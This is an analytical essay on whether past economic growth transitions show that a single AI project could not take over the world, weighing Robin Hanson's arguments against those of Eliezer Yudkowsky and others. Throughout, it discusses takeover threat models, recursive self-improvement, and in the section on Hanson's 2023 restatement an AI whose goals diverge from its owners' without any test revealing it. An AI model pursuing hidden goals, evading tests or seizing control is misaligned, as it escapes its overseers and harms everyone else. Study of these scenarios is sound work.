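# Past growth transitions as evidence on whether one AI project could take over the world

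## What a growth mode is, and what the argument claims

Economists who study the very long run often divide human history into three periods, when people lived mainly by foraging, then by farming, then by industry. Growth was far faster in each period than in the one before it. The economist Robin Hanson treats each period as a growth mode, a long stretch in which the world economy, or the human population before economic records existed, grows at a roughly steady rate. A growth transition is the change from one mode to a much faster one. Hanson thinks that machines able to do most human mental work could set off another transition, and he looks to the earlier ones for hints of what it would be like.

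One of those hints concerns who would gain. Some researchers fear a takeover, in which a single project (a company, state programme or small team building advanced AI) pulls so far ahead that it or the people who control it hold most of world output or can overrule everyone else. Hanson answers that the transitions to farming and industry produced no takeover, and that the gains have spread more widely with each transition. He infers that a takeover by one AI project is unlikely. His best-known opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Hanson is comparing AI with the wrong events.

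### Growth in steps

The idea of distinct modes rests on curve fitting. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) started with the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce. He used newer population figures for the time before 10,000 B.C. and looked for a simple formula that would fit the whole series, 54 data points covering two million years. For most of that span the numbers are population estimates, and the oldest are rough. Population stands in for output because people lived close to subsistence, so more output meant more people.

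Anything that grows at a steady rate doubles at fixed intervals, and the length of the interval is its doubling time. Hanson's simplest formula adds up several quantities of this sort:

W(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each T is a doubling time and each A is the size of that part of the economy at the starting date. A part with a short doubling time can be too small to visibly affect the total for thousands of years. But it doubles more often than the other parts, so it eventually outweighs them, and from then on the whole economy grows at its pace. A transition can therefore look abrupt even though every part has been growing steadily.

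The plain sum fits well, but only with an extra term between farming and industry that doubles every 58 years. Hanson had no natural interpretation for this term, which seemed to be there to smooth the transition. So he tried combining an old mode x and a new mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Setting a = 1 gives ordinary addition, a large a gives a sudden switch to whichever mode is bigger, and an a close to zero gives a slow changeover. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

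| | Plain sum | CES version |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Speed-up from foraging to farming | about 270 times | about 250 times |
| Speed-up from farming to industry | about 57 times | about 144 times |

The foraging figure is easy to check by hand, as Hanson does with round numbers in a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. About 10,000 protohumans were alive two million years ago, and about 4 million modern humans were alive just before farming began. That is growth by a factor of 400. Eight doublings make 256 and nine make 512, so 400 is about 8.6 doublings. If the doublings were evenly spaced, each took about 230,000 years, but two population figures can't show whether they were.

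The two figures for industry differ because the CES version puts the world in the middle of a slow changeover, with the new mode outweighing the old only from 2020. Until then the economy grows at a blend of the two rates. At the halfway point the blend is a simple average, which gives a doubling time of about 12.5 years. But world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to figures from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. That is some reason to distrust the CES version's 6.3 years, although Hanson prefers that version. Open Philanthropy also describes the record differently, as growth that sped up more or less continually as the economy got larger, with no need for separate modes.

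### The next mode

Hanson guesses at what comes next by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble an earlier one. He counts the growth of animal brains, which doubled in maximum size about every 34 million years, as a mode before foraging, which gives him one more past speed-up to use. In the CES version, the doubling time then falls from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The plain sum gives a new doubling time of about three weeks to four years, depending on which past speed-up is used.

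In the IEEE Spectrum article he estimates a new doubling time of a week to a month. The arithmetic is a little loose. The article's figures are a doubling of industrial output every 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, which would give three weeks to three months. A week to a month follows only from the 6.3-year doubling time. His first announcement of the idea, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave one month to four years, and the abstract of a later version of the paper, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, gives "days, not years". These estimates all come from much the same data. The model gives some support to the view that any further transition would be very fast, but hardly any to a particular number of weeks.

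The date of the next transition is even less certain. World product doubled about nine times under foraging and seven under farming, and had doubled ten times under industry by 2008, so by this count a transition is already overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come around 2075. Hanson also refitted the CES version using only the data up to 1900. The doubling time of industry came out at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full series, but the date at which industry outweighs farming moved from 2020 to about 2060.

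### Forecasting from past cases

To work out who gains, Hanson relies on a distinction from psychology, which he sets out in a June 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, quoting Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Someone planning a new kitchen can list the jobs, estimate how long each will take and add up the times. This is the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case at hand. Or they can ask how long other people's kitchens took, which is the outside view. The other kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. The share of them that ran late is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. People tend to trust their own plans too much, and small errors in the details of those plans add up.

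Hanson uses past growth transitions as the reference class for AI. The relevant base rate is how often a small group ended up with most of the new world. His post lists perhaps four transitions: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He also sees a trend in which early adopters gained each time, but by less than the time before. He attributes this mostly to better sharing of information and wider economic interdependence, so he expects "only a moderate amount of inequality" from the next transition.

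A weakness of the method is the choice of reference class, because with so few cases, including or excluding one can change the result a lot. Farming and industry alone give a base rate of zero out of two. If the rise of humans is included, with the species counted as the group that gained, the rate becomes one out of three. Hanson acknowledges this weakness in a 2013 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), where he calls the record a "useful, if weak" starting point and says that no hidden law makes such events alike.

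### The motion at Jane Street

The two men argued the point at length on a shared blog in 2008, and in June 2011 they debated it in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion, which Hanson gives in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), was that compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". First movers are the groups that adopt a new way of growing before others do. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against.

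Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Hanson won by one vote, but his side had lost seven votes and Yudkowsky's had lost 13. The larger shift was towards being undecided. Hanson made little of his win, remarking that contrarians usually come out ahead in such debates.

The motion compares an AI leader's share of the world with the shares that earlier first movers got, so it is weaker than the claim that one project will take over the world. If the first farmers ended up with a twentieth of their world and an AI leader ended up with a third of ours, the motion would be true without a takeover. But rejecting the motion is a reason to doubt a takeover, provided that first movers in farming and industry got only modest shares.

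### Which first mover?

Whether the first groups to enter a new growth mode took over the world depends on how large a group one counts. In his opening remarks at Jane Street (transcribed in Hanson and Yudkowsky), Hanson considers groups of several sizes. Edinburgh gained something from entering the Industrial Revolution early but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer. Farming spread about half by farmers taking territory and half by their neighbours copying them. The first humans displaced their rivals.

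When the winner is a species or a region, thousands of rival groups share the gains, and it may be that none of them can command the others. A state, by contrast, has one government and an army. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson thinks that Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a good deal relative to outsiders. The fear of an AI in a basement is about a single project, which is smaller than a state.

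So we have to ask separately whether a project, a state, or a region or species has ever captured most of the gains from a transition. The answer for a region or species can be yes without making a yes for a project or a state much more likely. A commenter under *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* objected that Hanson's arguments do not apply to states that begin with a large part of the world's research resources and can keep secrets. An AI project that works for such a state, or that a state seizes, starts from a much stronger position than a small team does.

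### The arithmetic of a head start

A simple sum shows how much the starting position matters. Suppose that a leader has a share s of world output and begins to double, while everyone else stands still. After n doublings its output is s × 2ⁿ, against 1 − s for the rest of the world. The two are equal, and the leader has half of the total, when

n = log₂((1 − s) / s)

| Leader's starting share | Doublings to reach half | Time at 15 years per doubling | Time at 1 year | Time at 1 month |
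|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 24 years | 1.6 years | 7 weeks |
| 1% | 6.6 | 99 years | 6.6 years | under 7 months |
| 0.1% | 10 | 150 years | 10 years | 10 months |

A leader starting from a thousandth of the world economy needs only about six times as many doublings as one starting from a quarter. The speed of growth matters far more than the starting share, so it is useful to measure a head start in doublings, by dividing its length by the leader's doubling time. The same commenter pointed to the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests. At 15 years per doubling, four years is about a quarter of a doubling, enough to raise the leader's output by a fifth. At one month per doubling, it is 48 doublings, more than enough on paper for the leader's output to far exceed the rest of the world's. Hanson accepts the principle. Answering a question at Jane Street, he said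 that a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month.

Forethought, a research group, applies this kind of calculation to a company in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). It supposes that an AI company has acquired $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The gap is a factor of 400, the same as the whole growth of the human population under foraging, and the company has nine months to close it before a rival catches up. Nine doublings would take its capital to $512 trillion, so it would have to double every month. Forethought estimated that doubling would take closer to a year in the period just after AI matches human abilities across the board. At that pace, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought adds in a later note that fast enough doubling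 is more plausible if a burst of AI-driven software progress comes first.

These calculations are illustrations, and they overstate how quickly the leader would gain share because they assume the rest of the world does not grow. If the leader doubles every year and everyone else doubles every two years, the times in the table's one-year column double. If both grow at the same rate, the leader's share stays the same.

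Trade makes that last case more likely. No country makes everything that growth requires, and advanced chips alone depend on firms in many countries. The leader also earns more by selling abroad than by keeping what it has to itself. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build robots, which would then stay in Germany and build more. A leader could refuse to trade, but its output would drop sharply, and a drop of two-thirds would set it back by 1.6 doublings.

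Copying also limits the leader by ending its head start. Once the others have the same technique and grow at the same rate, shares stop changing, so the leader's final share depends on its starting share and on how many more times it had doubled than the others by then. If the others had not grown at all until that point, a lead of three doublings would take a country from a quarter of world output to 73%, and a company from 1% to about 7%.

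## Hanson's case that gains will again be widely spread

A head start gives the leader only a modest share of the world if rivals soon copy the leader, or if the leader cannot grow without them. Hanson thinks both conditions have become more common over time. In a few paragraphs of *Outside View of Singularity*, he explains the shrinking gains of first movers but does not measure them. His explanations concern generations, information and trade.

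Some of these explanations concern limits on how far one population replaces another, not limits on a leader's share of output. A leader could end up with most of the world's output while everyone else survived, raised children and kept their customs.

### Generations

Each doubling time now spans fewer generations. If a generation is 25 years, the doubling times in Hanson's growth model are about 9,000 generations under foraging, about 35 under farming and less than one under industry. Hanson supposes that a first mover's advantage lasts for some fixed fraction of a doubling time before others find similar innovations. If so, the advantage has shrunk from thousands of generations to less than one.

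That matters when the people who hold an insight spread it by having more surviving children. A group that grows 1% faster per generation than its neighbours would replace them completely over 9,000 generations. Over 35 generations it would grow about 40% relative to them, and over one generation only 1%.

The number of generations does not affect the gain in output. An advantage that lasts half a doubling time raises the leader's output by about 41% while the others stand still, whether that takes 100,000 years or seven. Hanson limits the leader's share by supposing that the advantage lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time, and he offers no evidence for this in the post. If the economy doubled every month, rivals would have to catch up in about two weeks for the same fraction to hold.

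Hanson warns that this explanation depends on generation times staying about the same, which they might not. If a new worker is a file that takes an hour to copy, more than 700 generations fit in a month, and the trend reverses. He therefore puts more weight on information and trade, where he thinks the trends are fairly robust.

### Information and trade

A new insight spreads mainly by displacement when groups cannot learn from one another, as those who have it replace those who do not. If groups can learn from one another, it also spreads by diffusion, as other people adopt the technique instead of being replaced. In *Friendliness Factors*, one of the 2008 posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson points out that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry produced far less lopsided results. He attributes the difference mainly to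 information leaking more easily, partly because people had come to share more standards.

Diffusion limits a leader's share of output. But Hanson's trend is in how well people can share what they know, and a leader with a valuable secret has good reason to keep it. A commenter under *Outside View of Singularity* objected that outsiders can usually work out how a farm or a factory does things, whereas an AI's code can stay on its owner's server. When Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote guest posts for the debate, raised secrecy with him, Hanson replied that he had never said secrets are never kept. He claimed only that human projects leak much more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, which could be true even if a project kept its main technique secret for years.

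Trade spreads gains because a firm that depends on others for its inputs cannot easily drive them out, and some of what it gains goes to them. Hanson argues that Britain gained only modestly over its neighbours because Western Europe was already so interdependent that it industrialised more or less as a unit. He expects smaller groups to find it harder to displace others as the interdependent area grows.

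Trade protects suppliers well against displacement, but less well against a very unequal split of the gains. If a leader spends $20 on parts for every $100 of goods it sells, its suppliers grow as it grows but still receive only a fifth of the revenue. Whether they can negotiate a larger share depends on how easily the leader could buy the parts elsewhere or make them itself.

*Friendliness Factors* also gives a longer list of factors that make the best competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and some of them favour the leader. Past wins may help a competitor win again. A resource may be worth much more than the effort needed to seize and defend it. Quality may depend on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input, which he thinks matters most. Even if leaks and trade both increase, these other factors could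 increase faster, and Hanson's two robust trends would then be a poor guide to the result.

### A team that tried to improve its own tools

No single project started farming or industry, so past growth transitions provide little evidence about single projects. Hanson used the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a case at that scale.

Hanson begins with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself. Each round of better tools speeds up the next, until the firm's costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. In 1962 Engelbart proposed something similar with computers, though he never suggested that his team would take over the world. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse most of them had ever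 seen. The team had seen the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone and had years to use its own inventions, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson argues that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubts that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

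Engelbart's case is useful because his team had a long lead in ideas but gained little from it. It is only one case, however, and its circumstances favour Hanson's conclusion. Engelbart showed his work in public, which UberTool would never do, and his tools left the inventing to people. A project whose tools could invent might supply many of the small insights itself, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects.

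### The race to copy a brain

Hanson describes most fully how a race to build AI might go in *Emulations Go Foom*, a November 2008 post in the same collection. "Foom" is slang for one system's power growing extremely fast. The AI in the post is an emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks as the original did.

Hanson argues that an emulation has little commercial use if it costs more to run than any human worker earns, but that exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. He thinks nobody able to raise the money would believe the pitch while a project with a 1% chance of success costs a trillion dollars. In his scenario, dozens of groups try once the cost falls below a billion. Most fail within a decade, and the rest learn what to avoid.

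Hanson doubts that the first project to produce a clearly sane and cooperative emulation could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He cannot think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so rivals would not have to start over to copy the winner. He also expects that news of even a very expensive success would attract enormous investment.

The number of entrants matters less here than one might expect. If 50 projects each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one succeeded, but only a 9% chance that two or more did. The lead stays short because rivals work along similar lines and hear about the first success.

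The leader must next make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expects the cost to fall by several orders of magnitude fairly easily and then more slowly, with most of the savings coming from many small improvements. Once the cost is well below the wages of some profession, a project starts selling because the revenue is too tempting, even though selling risks more leaks. Regulators and customers may then need months or years to accept the product. Different projects may be the first to emulate a brain, the first to sell, and the first to reach very low costs.

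Hanson expects much more inequality than computers produced. The leader might earn many trillions more than its rivals, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, he does not see how anyone could get far enough ahead to take over.

Hanson's expectation that gains will be widely spread seems to conflict with his own growth forecast. If output doubles every month, a year's lead is 12 doublings, which would take a leader from 1% of world output to nearly 98% if no one else grew. Hanson's scenario avoids this only because the year passes before the fast growth begins. The leader spends much of it with an emulation too expensive to use widely, and the economy speeds up later, when several projects are selling cheap ones.

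So a lot depends on whether the leader sells its emulations. If it cut its costs within the year and kept the emulations for its own use, the 12 doublings would be a real possibility. In the comments, Shulman described roughly this kind of project, staffed by copies of a few loyal people. Hanson answered that a profit-seeking project would scan people chosen for their sanity and earning power, and that even copies would quarrel, as twins and ideologues do. He conceded that one could imagine "an economically powerful Stalin" running such a project. His forecast is about commercial firms, so it is less reassuring about a state that does not need the revenue.

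### Less than 1%

In *Setting the Stage*, another post from the same month in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI, meaning one built directly by programmers, would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

The 1% estimate covers only some kinds of takeover. It excludes emulations, which Hanson thought would probably come first, in about two to six decades. It also excludes a state programme that is already powerful when its growth speeds up, and a company that pulls ahead over several years in full view. Someone could accept the 1% and still think a takeover by one of those routes fairly likely.

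Hanson's 1% estimate is also low partly because he expected emulations to arrive before hand-coded AI. He gave no exact odds in the post, but if he thought there was a one-in-four chance that hand-coded AI would come first, 1% overall would mean 4% in that case. Today's leading systems fit neither of his routes well, since developers train them on data, so it is hard to say whether the 1% or the 4% should apply to them.

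Hanson gave a second number on the same day, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post *The Weak Inside View*. Yudkowsky had asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue. Hanson answered that it would be "one or two bits of surprise", meaning a chance of between a quarter and a half.

A sudden takeover by one small project would break the pattern of past transitions. If the pattern has at least a 25% chance of breaking, and such a takeover has less than a 1% chance of happening, then the chance that a break would take this form is less than 1 in 25. That figure can't be derived from growth history, because it concerns what happens when history stops being a guide. It has to rest on Hanson's view of innovation, in which progress consists mostly of many small steps by many people. Yudkowsky rejects that view for AI, so his estimate and Hanson's would still differ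 even if they agreed about the growth record.

### Restatements from 2016 to 2023

Over the following years, Hanson put more weight on this view of innovation. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2016), he said a hard takeoff (a very rapid rise to superhuman ability) was very unlikely because the human brain seems to consist of many modules with different structures, so improving one module does little for the whole. If a task spends equal time in each of 50 modules, making one of them ten times faster saves less than 2% of the total time.

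Two kinds of evidence could change the view of intelligence behind Hanson's argument. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by the research group AI Impacts, he wanted to see examples of single large innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance. He would also take notice of evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important feature of their architecture.

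The success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, prompted Hanson to restate his case in full in *AI Risk Again* (March 2023). He still expects a growth transition, probably to an economy dominated by AI, and still expects no takeover, but he forecasts a slower transition than he did before.

| | *Outside View of Singularity*, 2008 | *AI Risk Again*, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When the next transition comes | Perhaps overdue, and substantially overdue in a century | Some time in the next few centuries |
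| How long the changeover takes | A few years at most | Roughly a decade |
| New doubling time | A week to a month | A few months or less |
| Doublings in a one-year lead | 12 to 52 | 4, if output doubles every three months |

The change helps his case. Four doublings would take a company from 1% of world output to about 14% if the rest of the world stood still, while 12 would take it to 98%. The new figure also has some support from outside the growth record, since he estimates that a fully automated factory could already double in a few months. But he adds that another transition, to an even faster mode, might plausibly follow within a year or two. A lead that was harmless in the first transition could allow many more doublings in the second.

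Hanson then lists what a takeover by one small venture would require. The venture would have to stop others from using its key innovation while it grew. Its system would have to be far smarter than its rivals in most important areas and extremely good at coordinating its enormous operations. The system would also have to be an agent with plans of its own. For the outcome to be a disaster, its goals would have to come into conflict with its owners' goals without any test revealing the change.

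The list is long, which makes the whole story look improbable, but the last items matter only if the AI takes over against its owners' wishes. Owners who wanted to dominate the world would not need an AI with hidden goals, and perhaps not an independent agent either. Their difficulties would be keeping the innovation to themselves and managing something so large.

His argument about control has a similar limit. The people who run organisations already take some benefits for themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, and competition keeps these losses tolerable. Hanson thinks humans could live with AIs that ran ventures and took two or four times as much, and even with the equivalent of a coup in an occasional venture. That is plausible if each venture is a small part of the world, as he assumes, but a coup inside a venture that made up most of the world economy would be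 a takeover of the world.

Hanson cites past transitions as evidence that ventures will stay small. He grants that the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably came from a single underlying innovation, but writes that in each case "large parts of the relevant prior world exploded together". This describes the industrial revolution better than the rise of the first humans, whose rivals did not share in the explosion. Hanson can answer that those rivals were not part of the relevant world because they couldn't learn from humans. But to apply his argument to AI, we would then have to decide beforehand who will be able to learn from the leading project.

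A month later, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argued that very large single advances are rare, as are advances that improve abilities across the board and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features should be rarer still. If each feature had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But they may well not be independent, because a project would try hardest to keep a large and general advance secret, and such an advance might also give it better means of doing so.

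### The exchange with Liron Shapira

Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fears, replied to the March restatement in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He could not see what rule Hanson used to decide when to extrapolate from economic history. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, Shapira would study the bomb's physics, since knowing that no economic transition had ever been as quick as an explosion would not help. He thinks we should reason about AI from causes in the same way.

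Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would go, only an appeal to uncertainty. He also objected to the order of events in Shapira's story, arguing that an AI becomes overwhelmingly intelligent only after it has outgrown all the others, so its intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good reply to the fear of an AI that surprises everyone, including its makers, but it doesn't apply if the owners notice the growth and want it to continue.

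Hanson's position had changed little when the two men debated in 2024. He thought that AI able to match people might be a century away, judging by how slowly machines were taking over human jobs. Once it arrived, he expected the economy's doubling time to fall from 15 years to about two months. He thought growth came from innovation and diffusion, with diffusion mattering more. He also argued that it is hard for a small part of the world to grow faster than the world as a whole.

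Shapira had two answers to this, which he worked out more fully after the debate. First, if diffusion is the bottleneck, it would barely slow a single very large AI, because an insight in one part of it can reach the rest in less than a millisecond. Second, shared growth has never included everyone. Horses were once an important input to the human economy, but they stopped growing with it when engines replaced them. Hanson's rule may still hold for everyone whose work or goods the leader needs to buy, but who those people are depends partly on the leader's technology.

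## Yudkowsky's case that farming and industry are the wrong comparison

Yudkowsky (2005) had already made much the same complaint as Shapira. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange, he told Hanson that no past situation is similar enough to AI for an outside view. He thought the method needed something close to repeated rolls of the same die. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people tend to choose their analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such requirement.

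### Three kinds of forecasting problem

Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in *The Weak Inside View*, one of the 2008 posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky. If every part of a system is predictable, as with a moon rocket, engineers can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before. If a task resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be optimistic about it, as with installing a new kitchen, past results are a better guide than a detailed plan. But some events change the causes that produced the past results, and Yudkowsky thinks those results then mislead too. In such cases, he thinks the best we can do is work out roughly how the new causes would operate and draw conclusions only where the arguments strongly favor one side. He calls this the weak inside view and thinks AI requires it.

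Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. He is confident that progress would speed up if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, but he declines to say by how much.

The weak inside view predicts only the direction of change, such as faster growth, so it can't settle whether one project would take over. That depends on quantities such as the length of the project's lead and its doubling time. Faster growth is compatible with a takeover and also with Hanson's economy of many competing AIs.

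Hanson argued that every comparison leaves out some details and that the right ones to leave out depend on the purpose, so he rejected the choice between surface resemblance and deep causes. A hammer's weight and volume matter for the cost of transporting it, while its colour and texture matter for hanging it on a wall. For growth in broad abilities, Hanson trusted the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tried them on real cases over decades. He thought Yudkowsky was relying on concepts of his own that hardly anyone had tested.

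Yudkowsky answered that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI already assumes most of the conclusion that AI will be like the rest. He preferred to predict from how a thing's parts work. For example, we can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know what its poison does to the connection between nerves and muscles. The second kind of prediction works even if nobody has drunk hemlock before.

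Hanson's rule sensibly protects against theories that fit the past only because someone designed them to. But economists tested their concepts on economies in which people did the inventing, so we can't infer from the concepts' success there how well they work when software does the inventing.

### The first replicator

Yudkowsky offers two precedents of his own in which the winner took nearly everything. One is the origin of life. For billions of years after the Big Bang, a long-lasting star did not make later stars last longer. Then a molecule, or perhaps a cycle of chemicals, began copying itself.

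Yudkowsky supposes that the odds of a self-copying pattern forming by accident were 1 in 10³⁰. Ten billion copies would raise the odds of finding one to 1 in 10²⁰. The copying errors mattered more than the number of copies, because some faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became more common and produced further variants. This was the first search in which each success became the starting point for the next. Yudkowsky calls a process that finds rare and effective designs an optimisation process, and evolution was the first.

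All life on Earth descends from the first replicator. An observer who knew only about stars and rocks could not have predicted squirrels by extending past trends. The replicator also did not depend on trading or sharing improvements, because no other process was searching for them.

Hanson accepted almost all of this history. It also fits his view that gains stay concentrated when know-how can't spread to others, since nonliving matter can't learn to replicate.

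The case is also weaker evidence for a takeover than it appears. Yudkowsky grants that evolution took over, and that few if any copies of the original pattern survive. Its descendants have competed with and eaten one another ever since. So all later competitors can come from one source without any of them being in charge. The AI equivalent would be rival systems that all descend from one project's design but that the project might not control.

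### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's other precedent is the human mind. Humans and chimpanzees split about five million years ago and still share about 95% of their DNA. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. It has almost the same main areas as a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees play no real part in our economy.

In the 2008 post *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagines two observers arguing about early humans. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees should be about 95% as good as humans at trading ideas. He adds that they should benefit even if they are worse at everything, because of comparative advantage, the principle that a weaker party can still gain by specialising and trading. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would be worth.

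Hanson's argument about trade holds only if the gains exceed the cost of dealing with the other party. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain only before that cost is subtracted. If a helper adds $5 of value but takes $20 worth of someone's time to instruct, no trade takes place.

Hanson replied that humans won so completely because of the species boundary. Genes for a better brain could not pass to chimpanzees, so the improvement could spread only by humans displacing others, whereas later innovations also spread by diffusion. In a summary written after the 2011 debate, he wrote that those who took up farming and industry second still made big gains, but chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor complement them well enough to benefit.

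He also doubted that the human brain contained any great advance in design. He thought our main advantage was culture, which lets people accumulate insights and pass them on through language. Culture brings only small benefits until it has enough support, so a modest difference in brains could have had enormous effects.

Yudkowsky thought it obvious that AI innovations would not spread to humans the way farming and industry had. A person cannot install a better algorithm in their own cortex, so humans would be left behind even if AIs traded improvements with one another. Hanson, however, had asked why other AIs would not soon have the same improvements. A world in which AIs as a group outgrew humanity would be very bad for many people, but no single project would have taken it over. Yudkowsky's case for a takeover by one project therefore also requires that improvements not spread easily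 between AIs. He argued that they would not, because AIs built on different designs would find it hard to use each other's discoveries.

### Improvement that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky expects AI to bring a more drastic change than farming or industry did. Evolution produced increasingly complex animals, but the process of evolution itself rarely changed. Sex was an exception, since it allowed genes to recombine. People have invented writing and science, which help them think, but they still use the brains that evolution gave them.

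Suppose a programmer writes a better way of storing and retrieving memories. The programmer now has a better program. If an AI writes it, the AI can install it in itself and look for the next improvement with a better memory. Yudkowsky describes the change as one from

y = f(t)

to

dy/dt = f(y)

where y is the ability of the system and t is time. In the first case something outside the system, such as evolution or a team of engineers, drives the improvement at its own pace. In the second, the rate of improvement depends on how able the system already is. His illustration is a bond. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the total received after 30 years is $300. An owner who can reinvest every payment at the same rate has about $1,745 by then.

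The bond shows that feedback matters, but reinvesting the interest produces exponential growth, which the world economy already has, rather than an explosion. The outcome depends on the form of f, as three simple examples show, with y starting at 1 and time in arbitrary units.

| Rate of improvement, dy/dt | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| √y | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| y | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
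| y² | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

With √y, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the system's ability to find them, and growth slows. With y², each doubling takes half as long as the last, and y becomes infinite in the equation after one unit of time. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know f, and he says equations like these can't really describe a self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky thinks the middle row is unlikely, and he explains why with the first nuclear reactor, where a small addition determined whether the reaction died out or grew. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite in layers. The outcome depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. At k = 0.9994, a single fission leads to about 1,700 in total before the reaction dies out. At k = 1.0006, which Fermi reached after the 57th layer, the reaction doubled every two minutes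 until he shut it down.

Yudkowsky uses k loosely for the number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI makes possible. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, might make itself 20% faster and use the time saved to find further speed-ups. If each round's gain is a fifth of the one before, the total gain never exceeds 25%. Eurisko, a 1980s program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for making rules. It won a championship in a war game called Traveller but then ran out of useful changes to make. Yudkowsky expects a more capable AI either to stall like these programs or to take off, because a gradual rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

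This would explain how a small lead could turn into a large one, because one project might cross the threshold while a rival was just short of it. How much that matters depends on how many doublings the leader completes before the rival crosses too.

Yudkowsky cites the evolution of the brain as evidence that the threshold is within reach. Under roughly constant pressure from natural selection, the step from *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He infers that better brain designs had not become harder to find by then. He adds that human reasoning has many visible flaws, which should leave plenty to fix.

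Hanson thought this proved too little. Someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car, and an AI able to change its own design might not know how to improve it. Feedback loops are also common, since people have always used tools to make better tools. Hanson counts many dozens of factors that have affected growth over the last few million years, but only three times when growth sped up greatly and stayed fast. If "many dozens" means 60, the base rate is 5%. That is a reason to doubt that any particular new factor will transform growth, though self-improvement may be a much larger change than a typical factor.

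### Looking for the pattern in growth data

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. As he understood it, the theory predicts that the largest speed-ups came with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Farming and industry should matter much less in themselves. But the speed-ups that came with humans, farming and industry look roughly similar in size. Of five dramatic events in the early fossil record, perhaps two match the second group and none matches the first.

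Writing and science also don't seem to explain the later transitions. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for crops. Scientific habits of thought arose in many places without causing an industrial revolution. Hanson guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

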